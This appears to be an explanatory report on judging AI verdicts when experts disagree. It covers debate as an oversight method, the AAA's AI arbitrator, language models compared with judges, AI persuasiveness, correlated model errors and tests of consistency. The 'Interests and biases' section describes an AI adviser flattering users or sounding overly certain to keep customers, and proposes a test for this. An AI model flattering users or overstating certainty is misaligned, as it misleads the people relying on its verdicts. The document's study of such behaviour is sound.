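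Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, which requires that small changes in the probabilities of the steps not have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument that needs all 1,000 of its steps fails this condition, but one that rests on many overlapping pieces of evidence may pass because it still holds without a few of them. The paper gives the example of a programmer who runs enough tests to show that some code is probably right, even if no single test is convincing.

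The paper proves that an honest prover who can find a stable argument, made of steps that she can solve, will always win. It also proves that an honest estimator will win on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not there is a stable argument, without needing much more computing power than the prover has. However, the procedure rejects some correct arguments because they are not stable. In July 2026 a revised version corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

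This result is about idealised debaters, and it covers only questions whose correct answer has a checkable argument. It also requires people to judge the last small questions correctly. A dispute between experts may not meet either condition.

### What the experiments leave untested

Rahman's and Carro's teams both scored their judges on claims with an accepted answer, so neither study can show that debate leads judges to the truth when experts disagree.

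Judges might be choosing the accepted side for reasons mostly unrelated to the quality of its arguments. Rahman's debaters could cite sources, and on a settled question most good sources support the accepted answer. In a live dispute, both sides have papers to cite. If judges favour whichever side has more papers, debate will do well on settled questions but will lead judges to the majority view in a dispute, even when that view is wrong.

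The debaters probably knew the accepted answers too. Carro and colleagues told theirs to stick to an assigned line of reasoning, because AI models trained to be truthful might otherwise move towards the same position. Their earlier work found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, so a judge in these experiments may be detecting which debater is arguing against its own beliefs. If neither debater knows the answer, as in a real dispute, the judge loses that clue or, worse, is led by it to whichever side the AI favours.

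Some of the accepted answers may be wrong, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and no specialists in the ten topics checked them. A few mistakes would not change the main results much, but they matter more when the gains are small.

### Whether any experiment could test debate on real disputes

Mathematics offers the cleanest test, because a proof checker can verify an answer without relying on expert opinion. Researchers could collect conjectures that specialists had doubted and that someone later proved or disproved in Lean. Two AI systems that had not seen the result would argue about whether each conjecture was true, in front of mathematicians from other fields. There may be few suitable conjectures now, but there should be more as AI systems formalize more of mathematics.

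In other subjects, researchers could use old disputes that are now settled, again with AI systems trained only on text written before they were settled. They should report results separately for disputes in which most experts were right and those in which most were wrong. If judges did well only when the majority was right, debate would be leading them to the popular side. If they also did better than chance when the majority was wrong, that would be the best evidence so far that debate can help with open disputes.

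Neither test would show that debate works when the decisive evidence is missing. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 may be like this, since no debater could supply the missing animal tests and laboratory records.

The abc dispute is difficult for a different reason. All of the papers are public, and the mathematicians have already narrowed their disagreement to the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, which is what debate is supposed to do. But most outsiders still can't judge that step. AI debaters might be able to break it into smaller pieces, but if the two sides disagree about what the definitions mean, they may never reach a piece that an outsider can check.

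For disputes like these, researchers could at least repeat the debate with different AI models, different judges and the speaking order reversed. A verdict that kept changing would be unreliable, but even a consistent one could be wrong if the judges made the same mistake every time.

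## Arbitration: an AI that drafts binding decisions

A roofer and a homeowner who disagree about an unpaid bill need a decision now, even though researchers don't yet know whether debate leads judges to the truth. Many contracts send such disputes to arbitration, in which both sides agree to accept the ruling of a private individual, the arbitrator, instead of going to court. Courts will enforce this ruling, called an award, and rarely reconsider whether it was right.

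The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that has run arbitrations for nearly a century, offers an "AI arbitrator" that drafts awards, each of which a human arbitrator must sign. The service opened on 3 November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

### From filing to signed award

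The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure. Suppose the roofer wants $40,000 for extra work that the homeowner says she never approved. He pays $2,500 and files a claim, and she has ten business days to agree to the process. If she declines but their contract calls for AAA arbitration, the case goes to an ordinary arbitrator. If she agrees, he submits his arguments and evidence, she submits hers, and he replies, all without a hearing. They have ten business days for each step.

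The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal sources, and the parties can correct the summaries. If the AI left out an email in which the homeowner approved the work, the roofer could point this out. The AI also picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's list, and the AAA will replace the arbitrator if a party objects on grounds such as bias.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the arbitrator next reviews and edits the AI's summaries of the key issues. The AI then analyses each issue, the arbitrator comments on the analysis, and the AI drafts an award with reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing.

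The parties never see the AI's analysis or its draft. They can correct a mistake about what they submitted, but they learn about a mistake in the reasoning only when the award is final, and the arbitrator can then fix only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. The parties also can't compare the draft with the award to see whether the arbitrator changed anything.

If everyone uses all the time allowed, a case without a counterclaim takes 45 business days, or about nine weeks, plus the time for the parties' comments. The arbitrator normally has the last five of those days to finish the award. Most of the schedule is time for the parties to act, so faster drafting can save only a limited amount of time.

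The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% sooner. In October 2025, three weeks before the launch, its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* already listed savings of at least 35% and the same gain in speed, so those figures came from tests and not from parties who had used the service.

### Which disputes it takes, and how often people use it

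At launch, the AAA said the AI arbitrator was not yet suitable for complex or subjective cases, and it excluded disputes with live witnesses or complicated facts. This is sensible because documents alone may not show which of two people is lying about a conversation.

In March 2026 the AAA announced a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding prediction of how an arbitrator might decide (American Arbitration Association, 2026). By December the AI arbitrator was also taking commercial cases. The AAA's *Release Notes* from July limit the AI arbitrator to claims for money and rule out binding arbitration in California.

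Few people seem to have used the AI arbitrator at first. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *What Is the AI Arbitrator?* (2026) reports that the arbitrator had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it.

It would be more useful to know how often arbitrators change the drafts, but the AAA's rules, release notes and answers to common questions give no figure. *AI arbitrators*, by another law firm, Travers Smith, predicted that parties would want to know whether human review had confirmed or overturned each of the AI's decisions.

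### What makes an award correct

A "correct" award could mean the answer the law requires, the answer most arbitrators would give, or a decision the parties agreed in advance to accept.

The AAA built its system mainly to give the second kind of answer. *International Arbitration* (2026), by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that the training material included more than 1,500 past construction awards. Experienced arbitrators also helped refine the system. An AAA leaflet (American Arbitration Association, 2025) advertises that the result "reflects real arbitrator logic".

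Arbitrators can be wrong about the law, and a system that always gave their most common decision would avoid their occasional mistakes but repeat their usual ones in every case. Suppose a contract clearly denies payment to a contractor who reports extra work late, and the law requires arbitrators to enforce that clause. If arbitrators felt sorry for the contractors and awarded the money in 70% of such cases, the system would award it in all of them. If arbitrators instead enforced the clause in 70% of cases, the system would always enforce it, as the law requires.

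Past awards are a particularly risky source of legal knowledge because courts seldom correct them. A trial judge who misreads a statute may be overruled on appeal, but American courts generally can't cancel an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong. The training data could therefore include hundreds of awards that repeat the same error, with nothing to mark it as an error.

This may matter less in practice than in the example, because the AI also uses the legal sources that the parties submit. The homeowner could cite a court decision that enforces a similar clause. To find out whether the AI would follow it, the AAA could test the system on legal questions that arbitrators used to get wrong and a higher court later settled. Comparing its drafts with old awards would show only whether it decides as arbitrators do.

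### Language models compared with judges

Judges don't always do what the law seems to require either. In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The researchers varied whether an earlier decision supported the defendant's conviction and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The earlier decision had no detectable effect on the judges' rulings, but the defendant's portrayal affected them. The judges didn't mention the defendant's personal characteristics in their written reasons.

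Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025). Unlike the judges, the model followed precedent and was largely unaffected by sympathy, as law students had been in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several kinds of instructions to make the model respond more like a judge, but none worked.

The comparison included only 31 human judges across four versions of the case, or about eight per version. The precedent was also fairly weak, so a judge could have had good legal reasons to give it little weight.

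Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports a different experiment, in which GPT-5 and 61 federal judges considered a car accident involving two states. The main question was which state's law applied. Some versions of the case used a firm rule, which picks the state where the accident happened, and others used a looser standard, which picks the state with the closest connection to the dispute. GPT-5 always gave the answer the researchers considered legally correct, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party this time.

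The judges' score depends on the researchers' answer key. The score looks terrible, since tossing a coin would have got about 50%, but the key is most convincing for the firm rule. A looser standard exists to leave room for judgement, so a judge who weighs the connections differently hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

The legal scholars disagree about what the models' behaviour means. Posner and Saran call it formalism, the strict application of legal rules, and don't assume it is an improvement. They point out that judges can use their discretion to soften the law where it would be harsh. Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues cases before the US Supreme Court, is more enthusiastic. In 2024 he gave the briefs from 37 of the Court's cases to Claude 3 Opus, which reached the same result as the Court in 27. In the other ten, he often found its reasoning more persuasive than the Court's.

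Their disagreement is partly about values. People who think judges should never bend a rule will prefer GPT-5, while those who want mercy in hard cases may prefer the judges. But the first experiment should worry even people who want mercy, because the judges didn't disclose what had moved them. When judges don't write down a reason, the losing party can't argue against it, as it could against an open appeal to mercy.

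These experiments are weak evidence of how the AAA's system behaves, because they tested general models with no special training on awards. If arbitrators often soften harsh contracts, a system trained on their awards may too.

### Why a ruling can bind without being shown to be true

An arbitration award binds both parties because they chose the procedure and the arbitrator followed it. Arbitration is much better than a coin toss at finding the right answer, but the two have the same kind of authority. If two neighbours agreed to settle a boundary dispute by tossing a coin, the loser would have to accept the result, even though the toss is no evidence of where the boundary is.

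One can therefore defend an AI arbitrator without showing that its drafts are correct. *Practical Exposure to AI*, by the AAA's technology chief (Didia, 2026), describes the goal as preserving "trust, legitimacy, and party consent". If a roofer and a homeowner both prefer a cheap decision in two months to a better one in a year, there seems to be little reason to stop them.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who became head of civil justice in England and Wales in 2021, made a useful distinction in 2026 between machine decisions that people choose and those that others impose on them. The AAA's service is chosen, since both parties have to opt in. A government office that used AI to reject appeals over disability benefits would be imposing its decisions. Without the applicants' consent to rely on, it would need much stronger evidence that the decisions were right.

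A homeowner might sign a builder's standard contract without noticing a clause that sends disputes to an AI. She has formally consented, but she had little real choice if every builder in town uses the same contract. Her consent means more if she gives it after the dispute begins, when she knows what is at stake.

Consent gives the parties a reason to obey an award, but not a reason to believe that it is correct. The homeowner can pay the $40,000 and still think, perhaps correctly, that she never owed it. Likewise, if two virologists agreed to accept an AI's ruling on the origin of COVID-19, their agreement would not be evidence of where the virus came from.

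### A human with a thousand drafts to approve

The AAA relies on its human arbitrators to catch the AI's mistakes. Vos has warned that a human who has a thousand drafts to approve will approve them without checking them carefully.

Suppose 50 of those thousand drafts are wrong and checking one properly takes four hours. Checking them all would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. An arbitrator who carefully checks the first 20 will find about one bad draft and may decide that the rest need less attention. If she then skims and signs the other 980, she will issue nearly all of the 50 wrong decisions.

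The AAA's fee could add to the pressure. The $2,500 that the claimant pays has to cover the AAA's costs and the arbitrator's pay. If the arbitrator charges $500 an hour, the fee would cover at most five hours of work, even if the AAA kept nothing. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* complained in March 2026 that the AAA had published no firm guidance on how deeply the human arbitrator must review a case.

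As a safeguard, the AAA told arbitrators in general guidance from 2025 to check AI output against primary sources and to keep complete control of the decision, according to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026). The software also requires arbitrators to comment on the key issues before they set the amounts to award, but a fault allowed them to skip ahead without finishing their comments. The AAA announced in July 2026 that it had fixed the fault.

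People don't always accept an AI's judgment. Radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial often overruled the AI, but they were supposed to look at each image before seeing the AI's marks. The AAA could copy this procedure by asking arbitrators to read the submissions and record a provisional decision before they see the AI's analysis.

Publishing how often arbitrators change the drafts would help, but a low figure could mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them closely. The AAA could tell the difference by planting errors, such as a misread deadline or a missing invoice, in the drafts of simulated cases and counting how many the arbitrators catch.

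### When parties never agreed to the AI

Courts have started to deal with arbitrators who may have used AI without the parties' agreement. In its *Judgment on a Motion to Set Aside an Arbitral Award* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court annulled an August 2025 award in a dispute between Quebec's health agency and an association of care homes. The key legal authorities the arbitrator cited did not exist. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the judgment appears to be the first to set aside an award drafted by AI.

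That case was unusually easy to prove because the award cited invented authorities. If an AI had written the same award with real citations, the losing side might never have suspected it.

A dispute with Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, shows how hard such a claim can be to prove. In April 2025, John LaPaglia, a customer who had lost an AAA arbitration over game prices, asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, alleging that the arbitrator had handed the decision to AI. He cited statements in the award that were untrue or had no basis in the record, and a remark by the arbitrator about using ChatGPT to write a short article. His lawyers had also asked ChatGPT whether a passage from the award looked AI-written, and the answer was yes.

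The challenge was still pending in 2026, and the allegation is unproven. ChatGPT's assessment is very weak evidence, because language models are unreliable at recognising machine-written text. The remark about the article shows that the arbitrator had used the program for something else. Unsupported statements in the award would be a more serious problem, but humans make them too.

The AAA's own service avoids part of this difficulty because the parties know about the AI and agree to its use, but consent may not be enough everywhere. From 1 January 2027, a California law will forbid arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026). The firm considers it an open question whether safeguards like the AAA's will satisfy such laws.

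In its rules, the AAA asks the parties to consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which sounds a lot like part of a decision-making process. The AAA can argue that an arbitrator who is free to rewrite the whole draft has delegated nothing, but the AI also identifies the key issues before the arbitrator does. In the roofer's case, it might list whether the homeowner approved the work but leave out whether he reported it in time. An arbitrator who didn't notice the omission would have let the AI settle that point without ever ruling on it.

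## What an outsider can check before trusting an AI's verdict

A homeowner who loses an arbitration has almost no way to check whether the AI's draft was right, but outsiders can check much more in some of the other cases.

| Case | What experts disagree about | What could show the AI wrong | How soon | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether a proof works | A proof checker, given a formal proof | Hours to days | Whether the formal statement means what people think it means |
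| Forecasting | How likely an event is | Outcomes, over many forecasts | Days to years | Questions that never get an answer |
| Medical images | Whether a shadow is cancer | A biopsy, or a cancer that appears later | Days to years | Cancers that might have stayed harmless |
| Medical advice | What a good answer contains | A confirmed diagnosis, but only on which disease it is | Days to months | How to weigh safety, warmth and brevity |
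| Origin of COVID-19 | Whether it came from an animal or a laboratory | New samples or records | Perhaps never | Whether the stated odds are reasonable |
| Debates between AI systems | Little, because most test questions have accepted answers | The accepted answer | At once | Whether debate helps when experts disagree |
| Arbitration | Who owes what | A court, but rarely on whether the award was right | Months, if ever | Whether the award was right |

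Without a check such as a biopsy, an outsider has to judge the AI as Goldman's layperson judges a human expert, by its arguments, its agreement with others, third parties' appraisals of it, its interests and its track record.

### Arguments

An expert who answers quickly and smoothly in a debate may have met the objections before. Goldman considers such answers a weak sign of expertise in people, and they are an even weaker sign in an AI, which can answer almost anything quickly and smoothly.

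*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI has become. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

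| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent about eight more hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points.

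AI's lead in persuasion seems to come from how much it says. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims, and listeners could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false.

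The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but at the time it was strong enough to affect what people did with money. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

A convincing argument is evidence for its conclusion only if true conclusions are easier to argue for than false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure this, since a policy is not simply true or false. Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims gives a rough estimate. After hearing a single AI adviser, judges sided with it 84% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 63% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. The likelihood ratio is 84 ÷ 63, or 1.33, so learning that the adviser had persuaded a judge would move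 even odds only to 4 to 3.

Arguments are more useful to a listener who checks them. If seven of an AI's 37 claims are false, someone who looks up five at random has a 67% chance of finding at least one false claim. Checking works only for claims that a layperson can look up, and it won't reveal whether the AI has left out the best evidence for the other side.

### Agreement between AI models

Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so an outsider who doubts one model gains less than one would expect by asking several and going with the majority.

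Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models come from three companies, and each was right 91–93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same pairs. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

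Suppose two models are each right 92% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The odds that one model's answer is correct are 11.5 to 1. If the models' errors are independent and both give the same answer, the odds rise to 132 to 1. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both models are right on about 88.8% of questions and both wrong on 4.8%, so the odds that a shared answer is correct are only about 19 to 1.

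Researchers often express this as an effective number of independent judges:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In a panel of ten judges that Hossain and colleagues built from smaller models, ρ was 0.21, making the panel worth about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges soon stops helping, because the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that with a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand voters are worth only about ten independent ones. The formula describes how much the vote varies by chance but does not predict how often the majority will be right.

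Even a unanimous panel of AI models can be wrong fairly often. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models reading questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent models of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

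A vote can also be less accurate than the best model in it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. An outsider would need an answer key to find out which model is best.

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

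Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is right. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), consensus among different models identified correct answers better than a single model checking its own work. Voting works especially well when a question has many possible answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that wrong votes can then be split among several answers, so the right one may win with less than half the votes. When two experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, there is only one wrong answer, so all the mistaken models vote for it.

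Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since models that correctly contradict a faulty key will all be marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues deliberately corrupted up to 10% of the key and found little change in the correlation for their ten smaller judges. A few faulty answers could matter much more for the three leading models, which disagreed with the key on only about 8% of pairs.

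### Whether an AI only counts experts' opinions

An AI trained on experts' writing might just report what most of them think. An outsider would then learn no more from its verdict than from counting the experts on each side.

Goldman describes two ways a second person's opinion can add evidence. She might reach it without relying on the first person, for example by running her own experiment. Or she might listen to his reasons, think of objections he missed, and agree only if his reasons survive them.

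An AI can sometimes work out an answer itself instead of repeating what experts say. Claude had no expert proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. An AI could also rerun the statistics in a disputed study and find a mistake the researchers had missed. But the same AI might repeat the majority view on the next question, and the two answers could look equally thoughtful.

Researchers could test whether an AI merely counts how many experts take each side by giving it old disputes whose outcomes it has not seen. Suppose most experts were right in 70 of 100 disputes. An AI that always sided with the majority would also be right in 70. Another AI sides with the minority in 20 disputes and is right in 15 of them, for a total of 80. If it had picked those 20 at random, it would have been right in only about six. Being right in 15 would be good evidence that it does more than count.

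Researchers could test an AI on an invented dispute, so that it can't answer from memory. They could write nine studies that favour one answer but share an obvious flaw, and one careful experiment that favours the other. An AI that counts papers would side with the nine. If the researchers then removed the flaw in a second version, an AI that weighs the evidence should change its verdict.

### Appraisals by others

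If experts wrote a benchmark's answer key, a high score shows that the system agrees with those experts on questions like the ones in the test. If experts disagree about 5% of the questions, a system could score 95% and still be wrong about every disputed one.

It also matters who runs the test. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments are more convincing than OpenAI's tests of its own models on HealthBench, because their organisers mostly rank other people's systems.

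Outside evaluators can do a lot with a customer's access, which is how Hackenburg and colleagues tested models from four companies. But they may need the developer's help to learn whether the test questions were in the training data, or whether the version they tested is the one people use. They also need to know about tests the developer did not publish. If a system is no better than human experts, and its developer runs 20 independent tests that each have a 5% chance of wrongly showing the system ahead, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

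Outsiders need much less cooperation to check a mathematical result, because they can test the proof instead of the AI. Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks on the Riemann proof and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He didn't need access to the version of Claude that helped find the proof.

Using one AI to grade another is risky. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because the judges marked shared mistakes as correct. The judges underrated models more accurate than themselves because a judge can't give credit for a correct answer to a question it got wrong. Other AIs would therefore tend to underrate an AI that was unusually good at settling disputes.

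### Interests and biases

Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire. She has a financial interest in testifying strongly, because her reputation affects whether they hire her again. A company that sells an AI adviser also wants customers to return, and may earn more if the adviser sounds certain or flatters them.

An outsider can test whether an AI is flattering its users by asking it the question in two separate conversations, once as a supporter of each rival expert. If the AI says the user's side is right both times, its verdict is useless.

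An AI may also have biases that its developer never intended. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich looked for one in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025). Four models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, wrote statements about 24 controversial topics, such as compulsory vaccination. The same models then assessed the statements, which were given either no source or a made-up one, such as a person of a certain nationality or another AI.

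UZH's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that four models' assessments agreed with each other more than 90% of the time when the researchers named no source. When the researchers attributed the same texts to "a person from China", all four models agreed with the texts much less. DeepSeek's model, which is itself Chinese, agreed up to 75% less on subjects such as Taiwan's sovereignty. Most of the models also rated a text slightly lower if they were led to think an AI wrote it.

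These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the result shows that models from competing companies can share a bias, much as human experts across a whole discipline can.

Who makes a claim can affect how much trust it deserves. Goldman points out that a mathematical claim deserves more trust from a professor than from a nine-year-old. An AI judging the origin of COVID-19 could reasonably give more weight to a virologist's description of an unpublished experiment than to a stranger's. But an author's nationality doesn't affect the quality of a written argument.

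### Track record

Forecasting has the best track record of the seven cases. The breast-screening trial provides a good record for radiologists working with AI, but not for an AI that overrules them. Medical AI has a record of diagnosing published cases. The American Arbitration Association has published no figures on how often its AI's drafts are right, and nobody has a record of finding the origins of pandemics.

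None of these is a record of settling disagreements between experts. The closest comes from Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, whose model picked the better of two research ideas more often than human experts did.

Some correct answers are better evidence of skill than others. Goldman notes that a doctor who picks the right medicine from tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed. A person guessing at random would get three yes-or-no questions right one time in eight, but would pick the right disease from a list of 1,000 three times in a row only once in a billion attempts. An AI that chooses between two experts therefore needs a much longer record of correct verdicts to be equally convincing.

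An AI's track record also covers only a particular version of it. A doctor with a good 20-year record is still the same doctor next year, but a developer may replace its model within months. The new version might be better on average but worse at the kind of dispute someone wants it to settle.

### Four tests that need no answer key

An outsider can reword a question to see whether the AI contradicts itself, for example by swapping the order of the two experts or asking whether a claim is false instead of whether it is true. If the AI contradicts itself on 20 of 100 questions, it can't be right more than 90% of the time across both wordings, because at least one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong. An outsider can also check whether its probabilities are consistent. If an AI gives a virus a 60% chance of a laboratory origin in one conversation and a 70% chance of an animal origin in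 another, it has made a mistake, because the chances of two competing explanations can't add up to more than 100%.

Rewording the prompt cannot reveal a mistake that the AI makes every time. Kohli tried three versions of the instructions on nine models and found that the models together still provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

Another test, recommended by UZH, is to ask the AI to judge a text both with and without its author's name. For a dispute, an outsider could also swap the names, putting each expert's argument under the other's name. If the AI still sides with the same name, it is not judging the arguments. The test fails when the AI can recognise the author anyway, as it surely would with Mochizuki's papers. UZH also suggests checking the result with a second AI, but in the Zurich study that would probably have missed the bias against Chinese authors,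 because all four models shared it.

A third test is to ask the AI what evidence would change its verdict. Suppose an AI gives an animal origin of COVID-19 a 70% chance. It also estimates a 50% chance that a frozen sample from a market animal contains the virus, and would raise its 70% to 90% if the virus were found. It must then lower its estimate to 50% if the sample is clean, because the two equally likely results have to average to its current 70%. If it would stay at 70% after a clean sample, its estimates are inconsistent.

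An outsider can ask the AI how a particular finding would change its estimate, then start a new conversation, add an invented report of that finding and see whether the estimate changes as the AI said it would. If it doesn't, the verdict may not depend on the reasons the AI gave for it. An AI could pass this test even if its reasons are bad or its starting estimate is far too high.

The last test is to look for predictions on which the rival experts differ. An AI could work out what each expert's view implies about an unfinished study, and the experts could correct any misreadings. If one expert gives a particular result an 80% chance and the other gives it 40%, observing that result would favour the first expert by 2 to 1. The AI should also commit to its own forecast in advance, so that the outcome counts for or against its verdict.

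Unlike the other tests, this one brings in new facts, so it can catch an AI that is consistent but wrong. But it takes time, and a single result rarely settles much. It also requires the experts to disagree about something that people can still observe. Two virologists might disagree about how the pandemic began and still expect the same results from every sample left to test.

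## How far to defer to an AI when experts disagree

*Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, by Pozzi and Jongsma, gives the example of a 68-year-old who goes to hospital with symptoms that could mean a dangerous heart condition or a less urgent stomach problem. The doctor suspects the stomach and wants to send the patient home with a follow-up appointment. The hospital's AI system gives a high probability of a heart problem and recommends immediate admission. Even if the hospital has good evidence that the AI is reliable, someone has to decide how much weight to give its verdict relative to the doctor's.

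Philosophers treat this as a question about epistemic authorities, which are sources whose word gives you a special reason to believe something.

### An authority need not be an expert

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) borrows a definition of authority from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. Roughly, a source is an authority for you on a subject if it is much better placed than you to know about it, can help you find the answers, and you recognise this. Experts have to know more than most people, but an authority only has to be much better placed to know than the person who relies on it. A medical student who isn't yet an expert could therefore be an authority for a friend who never studied biology.

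The philosopher Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that AI systems can be epistemic authorities. Lange thinks some might qualify, because they are more accurate than people at certain tasks and can find patterns in data that no person could. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) say that comparing AI to human experts is meant to show that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They add that something could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

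Majszak and Sartori are replying to Boisseau, whose 2026 article PhilPeople summarises. Boisseau argues that laypeople's trust in human experts whose reasoning they can't see doesn't justify blind trust in AI systems. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, go further and deny that AI can have real expertise, because expertise requires understanding. According to IBME's *New Publication*, a notice from a University of Zurich institute, they allow AI only "weak authority in certain contexts". But they think a person who has properly mastered an AI system can form a "hybrid" agent with it that can be both an expert and an authority.

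An AI's lack of understanding is a better reason not to call it an expert than to ignore its answers. A thermometer understands nothing about fever, but a parent should still trust its reading over a hand on the child's forehead. Understanding matters more in unusual cases. A doctor who knows why a drug works may realise that it would harm a particular patient, while a system that has only learned a pattern might recommend it.

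Giving authority to an expert paired with an AI doesn't help much when experts disagree, because two rival cardiologists could both master the same AI system and still reach contradictory conclusions with it.

### Replacing your own reasons or adding to them

Once an authority has given you an answer, you could set aside your own view or weigh it against the authority's answer. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends the first option, called pre-emption. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces her theory to Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law. Raz was mainly interested in what people should do, as when an arbitration award settles what the parties owe. Zagzebski applied the idea to what people should believe.

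The main argument for pre-emption, which Lange calls the track-record argument, goes roughly like this:

1. The authority is right more often than you are on questions of this kind.
2. If you always adopt its answers, you will be right as often as it is.
3. If you sometimes let your own reasons overrule it, you will be right less often.
4. You want to be right as often as possible.
5. So its answer should replace your own reasons.

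Suppose you are right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and an AI is right on 90%, with independent errors. You will disagree on 42% of questions, with the AI right on 36% and you right on 6%. If you overrule the AI in a random tenth of those disagreements and defer to it in the rest, your accuracy will be 87%, compared with 90% if you always defer.

The third premise is the weakest. It holds for someone who overrules the AI at random, but not for someone who can tell when it is likely to be wrong. A patient who discovers that the AI read another person's file should ignore its diagnosis, however accurate the AI has been in the past.

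Lange raises three objections to pre-emption. An authority may not have considered everything you know. If you have learned to trust a bad authority, giving up your own reasons makes it harder to notice that the authority is bad. You may also end up with an answer but no reasons for it. Lange thinks these problems are worse with AI, partly because AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt. That is truer of a program that prints a risk score than of a current chatbot, which can express doubt at length, whether or not the doubt is justified.

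On the rival "total evidence" view, an authority's answer is one more piece of evidence, though possibly a very strong one. You combine it with your own reasons using likelihood ratios, as you would combine two experts' opinions. If the AI has already taken your reasons into account, they add almost nothing, and you reach roughly the same conclusion as you would under pre-emption. The two views give different results when you have evidence that the AI lacks.

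### A 90% AI against an 80% doctor

Suppose the hospital's AI is right in 90% of cases like this one and the doctor in 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, that one of the two diagnoses must be correct, and that both were equally likely to begin with. The AI is right and the doctor wrong in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2), and the reverse is true in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). When they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is therefore about 69% (18 / 26).

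Strict pre-emption would leave your confidence at 90%, because the AI's verdict replaces all your other reasons, including the doctor's opinion. The difference matters if, for example, a risky operation makes sense only when the diagnosis is at least 80% certain. A defender could reply that pre-emption replaces only your own reasoning, not another authority's word, but then it doesn't tell you how to weigh the AI's verdict against the doctor's opinion.

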